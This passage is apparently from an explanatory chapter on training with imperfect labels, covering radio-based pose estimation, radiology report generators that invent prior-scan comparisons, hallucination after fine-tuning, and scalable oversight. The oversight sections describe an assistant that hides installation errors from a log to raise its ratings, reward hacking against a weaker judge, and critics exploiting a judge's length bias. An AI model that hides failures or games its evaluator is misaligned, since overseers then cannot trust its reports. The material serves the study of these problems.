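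Kelshiker and colleagues found more heart failure among patients examined with the stethoscope. But this comparison was not randomized, and doctors may have chosen the stethoscope for patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

Commercial use is growing anyway. Hodson (2026), in *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*, reports that Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, pays hospitals about $136 for each AI assessment of an ECG.

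### Body positions from radio reflections

*Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes RF-Pose, a system that estimates the position of a person's head, limbs and joints from radio waves. Its transmitter uses a thousandth of the power of WiFi. The waves reflect off people's bodies, and two rows of antennas, one horizontal and one vertical, record where the reflections come from. This produces 30 pairs of blurry maps per second, with a depth resolution of about 10 centimeters and an angular resolution of 15 degrees.

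No one could mark an elbow on such a map. The elbow may not even appear, because at these wavelengths the body reflects like a mirror, and a limb at the wrong angle sends the signal away from the antennas. The researchers attached a web camera to the radio sensor and recorded from both at once, with an average timing error of 7 milliseconds. The labeling rule was OpenPose, an existing program that finds people in photos. The camera image was the auxiliary input, and the radio maps were the target input.

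For each image, OpenPose produces a set of confidence maps. RF-Pose learns to reproduce 14 of them, one for each kind of body part, such as the left knee or the head. Each pixel contains a score for how likely that body part is to be there. Write $T^c_{ij}$ for OpenPose's score for body part $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$, and $S^c_{ij}$ for the radio network's score. The network's training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_c \sum_{i,j} \Big( T^c_{ij} \log S^c_{ij} + (1 - T^c_{ij}) \log (1 - S^c_{ij}) \Big).$$

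This is the same penalty as for the probabilistic labels from radiology reports, applied to every pixel, so it is lowest when the two scores are equal. The published formula swaps $T$ and $S$, probably by mistake, since that version would push every score toward 0 or 1.

The radio network reads 100 pairs of maps at a time, or 3.3 seconds, so it can combine maps that show different limbs as the person moves. With only six pairs, the accuracy score fell from 62.4 to 30.8.

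### Accuracy in view and behind walls

The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of everyday activity in 50 places around their campus, including offices, stairs and a cafeteria. They trained the network on 70% of the recordings in which the camera could see the people, and tested it in other places. They also tested it on people behind walls, who did not appear in the training data.

The camera next to the sensor could not provide the correct answers for these hidden people, so the team used eight other cameras that had them in view. The team marked the body positions in all eight views, combined the marks into three-dimensional poses and calculated how the poses would look from the sensor's position. They scored 1,000 images for each setting.

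Their measure is average precision, essentially the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. An estimated pose counts as correct if its similarity to the true one exceeds a threshold. The main score averages the results for ten thresholds between 0.5 and 0.95.

| | Main score | Loose match (0.5) | Strict match (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPose, people in view | 68.8 | 77.8 | 72.6 |
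| RF-Pose, people in view | 62.4 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| RF-Pose, people behind walls | 58.1 | 85.0 | 66.1 |

OpenPose has no score behind walls because it detects nothing there.

When people were in view, RF-Pose did better at the loose threshold than OpenPose, which supplied its training labels. OpenPose sometimes falsely labels a person in a poster or a mirror. But a wall with a poster reflects radio waves much like a bare wall, and most bare walls in the training data are correctly labeled as having no person. Since the radio signal doesn't show which walls have posters, the network learns to predict no person for either kind of wall. A model can average out label errors like these, which cannot be predicted from its input.

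RF-Pose scores lower than OpenPose when the match has to be exact, because its maps are too blurry to locate small body parts. It scored 51.9 for wrists, compared with 61.5 for OpenPose, but did slightly better on heads and hips. Zhao and colleagues attribute its advantage on heads and hips to its use of several seconds of data, while OpenPose processes one image at a time.

The main score dropped by only 4.3 points when people were behind walls. The true effect of a wall may be somewhat larger, because the hidden scenes contained at most three people, while the recordings with people in view contained up to 14.

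### Why the model works where the camera is blind

The camera determined which scenes had labels, but the radio network learned a relation between reflections and body positions. This relation also holds behind a wall if a person there produces reflections like those of a person in view. According to Zhao and colleagues, an ordinary wall weakens the signal but leaves its structure intact. The network also applies the same pattern detectors at every position on the map, so it can recognize a person behind a wall as similar to people it has seen in front of one.

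The researchers checked which parts of a radio map most affected the network's output. These were the parts showing two people, one in front of a wall and one behind it. The wall's reflection was strong but had little effect.

A second experiment also suggests that the signal keeps its structure. The researchers trained classifiers to identify 100 people by how their radio-derived skeletons moved as they walked. Accuracy was 83.4% for people in the same room as the sensor and 84.4% for people behind a wall. This is less direct evidence than the pose scores because each setting had its own classifier, and because a classifier could identify someone from a consistent error in how the network draws that person.

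The training data had to leave out the hidden people rather than label them as absent. If the researchers had also trained on scenes with people behind walls, using labels from the single camera, OpenPose would have found nobody there. Each hidden person would then have counted as empty space. Because the wall itself shows up on the radio map, the network could have learned to report that nobody is behind a wall. CheXpert's labels have the same problem when they count a finding as absent because the report does not mention it.

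A milder version of this may have occurred in the real data, since furniture sometimes hid people's arms and legs from the camera. If OpenPose left those limbs out, the radio network was trained on labels that were wrong because of furniture, which it might be able to detect.

### What would break it

The method fails if the barrier blocks the signal rather than just weakening it. Metal blocks these radio waves, and Zhao and colleagues show RF-Pose missing a person behind a metal cabinet. People block the waves too, so RF-Pose can miss someone standing behind another person, and in a crowd the reflections blur together. The radio also works only up to about 40 feet (12 meters).

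Even with a clear signal, the network could misjudge people behind the wall who are doing things that are rare in its training data. It fills in limbs that a reflection misses using the movements it has learned, and all of its training scenes were everyday activities on a campus, such as walking, sitting and talking. If someone were lying injured on the floor, reflections similar to those in training might correspond to a different position, and the network could draw a plausible but wrong skeleton.

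A user with only the radio sensor and its camera could not detect such an error. The eight additional cameras measured the accuracy for the people and walls in the test, but another building would need its own check. The same difficulty arises when people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully see. The ECG model is easier to check in a new setting, because doctors can send a sample of patients for an ultrasound, including some whom the model did not flag.

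## Report generators that describe scans they were not shown

A radiologist who compares today's X-ray with yesterday's may write that an effusion has decreased. Such comparisons give classifiers wrong labels. They cause a different problem for report generators, which learn to write the whole report from an image. If a generator is trained to write that report from today's image alone, it learns to write comparisons with scans it never received.

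*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) shows three systems that were given a single X-ray but wrote as if they had seen earlier scans. One system's report suggested that severe enlargement "may have progressed", and another's described the outline of the heart as "stable", which can delay treatment if it is false.

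### A guess written as a fact

Suppose 40% of the reports on X-rays that look alike describe the effusion as decreased, 35% as unchanged and 25% as increased. A classifier trained to predict "decreased" outputs 0.40, the average over what the earlier films could have shown, and a doctor can see that the prediction is uncertain.

A generator computes similar probabilities when it picks the next word, but the report contains only the word. If it samples, it writes "decreased" in 40% of such reports, and its word is right about 35% of the time overall ($0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2$). If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "decreased" every time and is right 40% of the time. If the patient has never had an X-ray, the comparison is always wrong. The generator is also unlikely to write "possibly decreased", because the radiologists who wrote the training reports could see the earlier film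 and had no reason to hedge.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where training rewards a plausible continuation, and the most plausible continuation is still a confident one when the model lacks the answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that even a model whose probabilities match real frequencies must produce some false statements about certain kinds of fact.

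### Removing the comparisons from the reports

Ramesh and colleagues searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "worse", and found at least one in 76% of them. The true share of reports with comparisons is somewhat lower, because "change", the most common keyword, also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine".

They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop two automatic methods. In the first, a classifier flags sentences that contain comparisons and GPT-3 rewrites them. Sending GPT-3 only the flagged sentences cut the projected cost from $92,000 to $16,560. In the second, a small biomedical language model called GILBERT marks each word as "keep" or "remove". For example, it deletes only the last word of "hilar prominence suggestive of pulmonary hypertension, unchanged".

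Scored against the hand edits, GILBERT had an F1 of 0.84 and the GPT-3 rewriting method had 0.56. This measure counts deleted words, so it penalizes GPT-3 for harmless rephrasing, and the test used only about 20 reports. The researchers chose GILBERT, which was also cheaper.

Deleting words can damage a report. GILBERT reduced one sentence to "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." In another, about a mass in a patient treated for cancer, it deleted the suggestion that the finding might be an effect of radiation. A sentence like "heart size is stable" is even harder to fix, because it only compares the heart with an earlier scan and leaves a program nothing to keep. For the test set, Ramesh and colleagues had a radiologist and two medical students replace such sentences with a description of the heart's current state, which a program cannot do from the sentence alone.

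The resulting dataset has 371,951 training reports and 2,188 expert-edited test reports. According to its page, *CXR-PRO* (2022), nearly all references to earlier scans were removed, but the number of keywords fell by only 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. Some of the remaining keywords are harmless, but "unchanged", which almost always implies an earlier scan, still occurs 12,956 times.

Ramesh and colleagues then retrained a system that selects existing reports or sentences to match an image. The best version's BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the correct report, rose from 0.229 to 0.235. The test reports contained no comparisons, so a system that makes fewer of them would score higher even if it described the image no better. They give examples of outputs without invented comparisons but do not report how many there were. A system that selects its sentences from cleaned reports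 would almost certainly make fewer invented comparisons.

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took a generator that composes its own text and trained it further on 19,806 reports that GPT-4 had edited to remove references to earlier exams. The share of its reports that referred to an earlier exam rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. They concluded that better data alone is not enough, but they had deliberately picked reports with comparisons, and GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references. By their keyword count, the edited reports still averaged 1.17 lines with a comparison and the retrained model's reports averaged 1.28, so the model may simply have reproduced the pattern in its training data.

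The same imperfect edits worked better in preference training, which shows the model both versions of each report and makes the edited one more probable relative to the original. The two versions differ mainly in their comparisons, so the training targets those even when the edits missed some. The share of reports with invented exams fell to 21–27% in three variants. The variant with the largest reduction also seemed to lose accuracy. In a blind review of 33 cases, 85% of its reports had a major error, compared with 64% for the original model.

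### Supplying the earlier scan

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, object that a generator trained on cleaned reports loses the ability to compare scans even when it receives both the current scan and an earlier one. Without changing the training, they measure how the model's internal activations differ between reports with and without comparisons, then shift the activations away from comparisons while the model writes. A hospital could turn the shift off whenever an earlier scan is available. On MIMIC-CXR, the shift lowered a classifier's score for invented history by only about a fifth, from 0.237 to 0.189.

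Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained generators with up to two earlier studies per patient, additional views, the technique and the reason for the exam. They then tested one model, MedGemma-4B, without any of this context and counted the reports that contained words such as "new", "stable" or "worsened".

| Section of the report | Trained on single images | Trained with context |
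|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression | 43.8% | 25.8% |

A likely reason is that the model was now given any earlier study, so it could learn that radiologists make comparisons when there is one and rarely do otherwise. A model trained on single images can learn only how common comparisons are overall. But Kang and colleagues changed several inputs at once, so the earlier studies may not account for the whole reduction.

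Some comparisons probably remained because the radiologists had seen more than the supplied studies. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) describes reports that compare a finding with several films from different dates, so a generator that receives only the latest of those films is still trained to write comparisons it cannot derive from its input.

Reports were more accurate when the context was also available during testing. For the largest model, the F1 for findings in the impression rose from 0.49 to 0.57. In a breakdown for MedGemma-4B, however, most of the gain came from context other than earlier studies and the notes on what the radiologist compared, which added only 0.003 to the F1 for the findings section and 0.012 for the impression.

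A generator also has to compare the scans correctly. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents a case of worsening pneumonia in which the developer's system and GPT-5.4 described the change correctly, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed a large effusion and reported two catheters that were not there. This is one case from the developer's own report. The developer acknowledges that subtler changes, such as a fracture that was hidden on the earlier film, are harder. For these, its product interprets each scan separately and then compares the results.

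### Imitating an expert who knows more

Report generation is an instance of a wider problem that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyze in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their outcomes learns that the expert chooses each box half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. Both are correct predictions about the expert. But when the model picks a box itself, it picks at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, although its chance of finding one is only one half.

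The mistake is to treat its own choice as evidence. Let $\theta$ be what only the expert knows, $a$ the choice and $o$ the outcome. For an expert's choice, the right update is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

For the model's own choice, the middle factor has to go, because the model chose without knowing $\theta$.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. With the middle factor included, it rises to 33%, so the imitator becomes more likely to repeat a choice that has just failed. In two of three simulated runs with the middle factor, the imitator mostly played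 a wrong machine by the end. In three runs without that factor, it mostly played the best one.

A report generator is in a similar position because each word it writes becomes part of its input. Once it has written "compared with the prior film", it continues as if the phrase came from a radiologist who had that film, which makes further comparisons more likely.

Training on more recordings of the expert does not remove this bias. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act while an expert who knows $\theta$ shows what they would have done at each step. Archived reports cannot provide this because they contain only what the radiologist wrote, not how they would have continued the model's draft. The bias is small if the model's input reveals most of $\theta$, which is a reason to give the model the earlier scan.

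### Facts a language model has not learned

When developers fine-tune a language model on answers written by people or other models, the answers can contain facts the model did not learn from its original training text. A common conjecture is that training on such facts teaches the model to guess.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, an older Google model. They collected 170 of the model's answers to each factual question, such as where a town is located, and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

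The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. With an equal mixture of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions was 43.0% at the best stopping point, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned all the facts, and accuracy was 38.8%. The damage was greater when every training fact was unknown. On questions the original model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8%. Stopping early or leaving out the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

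Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to answer without relying on what it knew, but later work points to interference between similar names as the main cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a drop of about 15 percentage points in a newer model and then trained it on invented facts. Facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", caused errors about real cities like Milan, while a million facts about places with random codes for names caused almost none. If the model were learning a habit of guessing, the names should not have made a difference. A penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model cut the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

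These experiments measure how a model loses facts it had learned, but the report generator was never given the earlier scan, so they are weaker evidence about invented scans than they first appear. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes a closer parallel from 2024: a fine-tuned model asked a question it cannot answer imitates the answers that accompanied unknown facts in training, so it guesses confidently if those answers were confident.

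### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The same finding suggests that changing the answers paired with unknown facts could help. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced them with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to 36%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered no longer fell with longer training.

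Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to long answers. They questioned a small model about each factual claim in 3,468 training answers and removed the claims it could not consistently recall, about a fifth of the total. If too little was left, they replaced the answer with a refusal. They compared this with a milder method that removes claims the model considers improbable. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned models' biographies of 500 people. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

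| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Claims the model could not recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

The milder method removed almost a third of the unsupported claims with hardly any downside. The stricter one removed more than three-quarters but also lost half of the supported claims. Nearly all its refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. Training on the model's own answers did not help, probably because those answers contain its mistakes.

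The best remedy depends on whether the missing information exists when the model is used. If the hospital has an earlier scan, giving it to the model is better than deleting comparisons from the training reports, because the doctor wants to know what has changed. A patient's first X-ray has no earlier scan to compare it with, so the training reports for such cases should contain no comparisons. A language model can also look up some facts, and Becker and colleagues consider retrieval better suited to adding knowledge than fine-tuning.

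Admitting ignorance is useful where neither is possible, but someone must first find out what the model does not know. This took Gekhman and colleagues more than 15 million model runs, and the results apply only to that model. Finding out is much easier in radiology, where the software already has a record of which scans the generator received. A hospital could use that record to add "no earlier scan available for comparison" to the training reports where it is true.

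## AI supervisors that know more or less than the model

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for safety. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

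A supervisor may lack the skill to judge a model's work, or may not see all of it. For example, a supervisor might read every line of a program without understanding it, or might be a skilled programmer who sees only a summary. Labels from radiology reports are more relevant to the second problem, because they mainly involve a difference in what the labeler and the model see.

### A small model as the supervisor

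Burns and colleagues studied differences in ability by using a small language model in place of the human. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they call the ceiling. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

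Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%, the PGR is $12/24$, or 50%. A student only as accurate as its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
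| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the preferences |

Almost every student did better than its supervisor, but the results were poorest on the last task, which developers need for RLHF. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably work badly on superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

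The confidence method produced the largest gain. It adds a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. This makes sense if the student already partly knows the task, but the term would also reinforce mistakes that the student has copied from the labels and predicts confidently.

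In these experiments, the supervisor and the student read the same input and differ only in ability. The supervisor's mistakes therefore depend only on what the student sees, like those of a rule that measures the heart on the X-ray itself. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero. Their students did copy some mistakes. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, though finding that peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

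The researchers give two reasons the experiment may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than a large model imitates those of a small one. The large models had also read human-written text that probably covered many of the test tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman skill. As a partial check on the second concern, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a newer network that had learned from images without labels. The newer network still did much better than AlexNet.

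### Which mistakes the student inherits

Later theory explains how a student can correct its supervisor even when both read the same input. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze examples that contain an easy clue, a hard clue or both. In a photo of a dog, the face might be the easy clue and the tail the hard one. A weak supervisor that can use only faces still labels photos with both clues correctly, and the stronger student learns from these photos that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then recognize dogs in photos that show only the tail, which the supervisor labels at random. This correction happens early in training, and when Oh and colleagues continued until the student fit every label, its error rate rose again to near the supervisor's.

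Adding more labels can harm the student in the same way as training for longer. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and student of identical capacity in linear regression. The student outperforms the teacher only when the number of teacher-labeled examples is within a certain range. Below that range the student learns too little, and above it the student also learns the teacher's noise. They cite a large study of language models in which additional teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage. By contrast, more data only helps an image model whose label errors are unrelated to the images.

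Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine what a strong model's pretraining contributes when it learns from weak labels. In their setup, pretraining has narrowed the search to a small region that contains the feature the model needs, but has not identified the feature. They prove that weak labels are enough to find it, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size of that region rather than of the whole input. This supports the idea that weak labels mostly draw out what a model has already learned, but leaves open how well they would teach it something new.

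A more accurate supervisor does not always train a better student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a linear student learns only the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent. In one example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the largest mistakes.

Unlabeled data is not always enough to tell which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs and supervisor labels but different true answers. Their formulas imply that training a student on one supervisor's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Only correct labels can distinguish the two situations. The same limit applies to Snorkel's label model, which cannot detect a mistake that all its rules share. Few correct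 labels may be needed, because the number depends on how many differences between supervisors are unresolved, not on the size of the student.

### Judges who cannot read the story

Debate, a method proposed in 2018, is meant to help a supervisor who knows less than the AI system. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments). The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments. A tool checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked those that matched as verified. After three rounds, the judge chose between the two answers.

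| | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Judge reads the story | At least 89%, from an earlier study | 93% |

In consultancy, where a judge hears from a single adviser, the judges' accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive, but in debates it rose with the debaters' persuasiveness. A debater can quote a passage that the other side omits, whereas a judge with one adviser has to guess what to ask for. *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*, an earlier study with human judges, found the same weakness in consultancy. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the wrong verdicts in that study occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

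Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Human judges made mistakes mostly because the honest debater argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks. In the three tasks where only the debaters could read an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did best when they read the article themselves. On the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate was little or no better than letting a weaker judge answer alone. Debate therefore seems to help more when the judge lacks information than when it lacks skill.

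The study also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges then accepted its answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the adviser's mistakes. In a debate, judges were much better at detecting when the stronger model had picked the wrong answer.

Recent results without hidden information are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the people started with a false belief. Debate raised their accuracy significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but that is only modestly better than a coin flip. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

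*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped on code and logic tasks only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate.

### Training against a weaker judge

All these experiments measure how well a judge does with fixed debaters. Judging is harder during training, because the model gets many chances to learn what the judge wrongly accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite model as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also learned to write a critique of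 the solution, and the judge read both.

In the baseline, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A model rewarded according to the reference answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed $(74.7-72.6)/(77.3-72.6)$, or 45%, of the gap between the baseline and that model. The researchers consider the stability more useful than the two extra points, because a team without reference answers would not know when to stop training.

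The critics could also exploit the judge's bias toward long answers. In early runs, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. A 150-word limit prevented this but left critics less room to explain a real mistake.

### An assistant that hides its errors

In RLHF, the supervisor may see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the user doesn't know whether it failed or the assistant never tried.

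The user has to average over what might have happened. Write $o$ for the log, $s$ for a possible course of events, $G(s)$ for its true value and $B(s \mid o)$ for the probability that the user gives it. The user's rating is then

$$\text{rating}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s).$$

The supervisor here averages over what it cannot see, just as an X-ray model averages over the earlier films it cannot see. Unlike in the X-ray case, the assistant can choose which log the user gets.

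In an example with invented values, when the log shows nothing, the user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the installation.

| What happened | True value | Log | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Installation failed, error visible | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | Silent | −1 |
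| Assistant skipped it | 0 | Silent | −1 |

Suppose half of all installations succeed. With normal logging, the average true value and the average rating are both $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 4 = 1$. When the assistant hides errors, the true value falls to 0.5 but the rating rises to $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$. Training on the ratings therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, and would still do so unless the user suspected a hidden failure more than 80% of the time.

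Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the system gets better ratings by making its supervisor overestimate the result. An overly suspicious supervisor can also cause harm. If only one installation in ten succeeds, the best choice is to skip it. But a user who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure rates skipping at −4.5, below the −3 for trying openly, so training favors the attempt. They call this overjustification, because the system accepts a worse result in order to look good. They prove that if the highest-rated behavior is not the best one, and the log always shows the same thing for the same events, the system must show at least one of the two problems.

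The paper also tests a correction for the user's limited view. In four small simulations, ordinary training always led to the wrong behavior, while training that was given the user's beliefs led to the right behavior in three, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings cannot show how much the user would object to the suppression itself.

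*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor model to search the full record of an agent's work for deception. The agent still gets its reward from an evaluator who sees the outcome, but a separate model checks the monitor's accusations. If it confirms one, the monitor is rewarded and the agent is penalized. On a simulated shopping task, the method was up to 39.8% better than the strongest alternative at completing tasks without deception. It also worked when the monitor was weaker than the agent, although all the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

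The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving. In the installation example, hiding errors raises the average rating by 1.5. If a monitor spotted the command every time, the penalty would have to be more than 1.5 to remove the incentive.

### Supervisors who find out more

A supervisor can also know more than the model, as when a radiologist has a patient's earlier films. The answer key in the mathematics experiment is a safe kind of extra information, because the question determines the answer and the model can in principle work it out. Even so, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that rewards based on the key carried over to new problems less well than the judge's rewards did. These key-based rewards also depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches it through faulty reasoning gets full credit.

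Better information for judging advice often comes later. A customer may like a recommendation at the time and regret the purchase a month later. *RLHS* (2025) has people give feedback after seeing a simulation of what follows from the model's advice. It addresses people's mispredictions of consequences, whereas Lang and colleagues study people who cannot see what has already happened. The simulation may be wrong, so it can't replace checking what actually happened to some users.

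Later outcomes often depend on facts that the model could not have known, such as whether the customer lost a job. These hidden facts do less harm than an earlier X-ray that the radiologist saw but the report generator can't see. The generator imitates the radiologist's words, so it learns to invent comparisons. A score only measures how the model's own choice turned out. Averaged over many customers, it favors the advice that works best given what the model can see, provided that luck is the only thing hidden. If the model can influence how the outcome is measured, the problem of the silent log occurs here too.

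### Five points of comparison

| | Image model trained on reports | Large model trained on a small model's labels | Debate about a hidden story | User with only a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has extra information? | Both sides | Neither | The debaters | The assistant |
| Can the model predict the supervisor's mistakes? | Some | In principle, all | Probably many | Many |
| Is the source of the labels an expert? | Yes, but a program reads the report | No | No | Not necessarily |
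| Is there an independent check? | New readings, CT, surgery | Correct labels | The story | The computer itself |
| Can the model influence the supervisor? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The user with a log looks most like the program that reads a radiology report, since each has only a short text about something the model sees in full. But radiologists leave out an enlarged heart because their colleague asked about something else, whereas the assistant learns in training to leave things out exactly where doing so improves its rating.

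The most useful question to carry over from medicine is probably whether the label errors depend on what the model sees. An image model can be more accurate than the report labels it was trained on when their errors are unrelated to anything in the image. But people who rate a language model's answers read those answers, so their errors can depend on what the model wrote. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list flattery and bragging among the behaviors that tend to get undeserved rewards, and a model can easily recognize both in its own text. Such errors are like those at the hospital where radiologists ignore the heart when they see tubes, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove them.

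Medicine also has an expert at the start of the labeling chain, but there may be no such expert for a superhuman system. The closest medical parallel is the ECG model, whose labels came from ultrasound instead of cardiologists.

The independent check is weaker in AI oversight than the table suggests. Burns and colleagues could calculate a PGR because they chose tasks with known answers, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly. A developer who already had such answers for a new system's work would need the weak supervisor less. Hospitals, by contrast, can often find out the right answer later from a CT scan or an operation.

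The last row shows the most serious difference. An X-ray does not change in response to how someone will label it. Suppose a judge rejects all bad answers except the 1% that contain a certain phrase. This error hardly matters for a classifier trained on a fixed set of verdicts. But a model trained to win the judge's approval can learn to put the phrase in every answer, and the judge will then accept all its bad answers.

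### How much carries over

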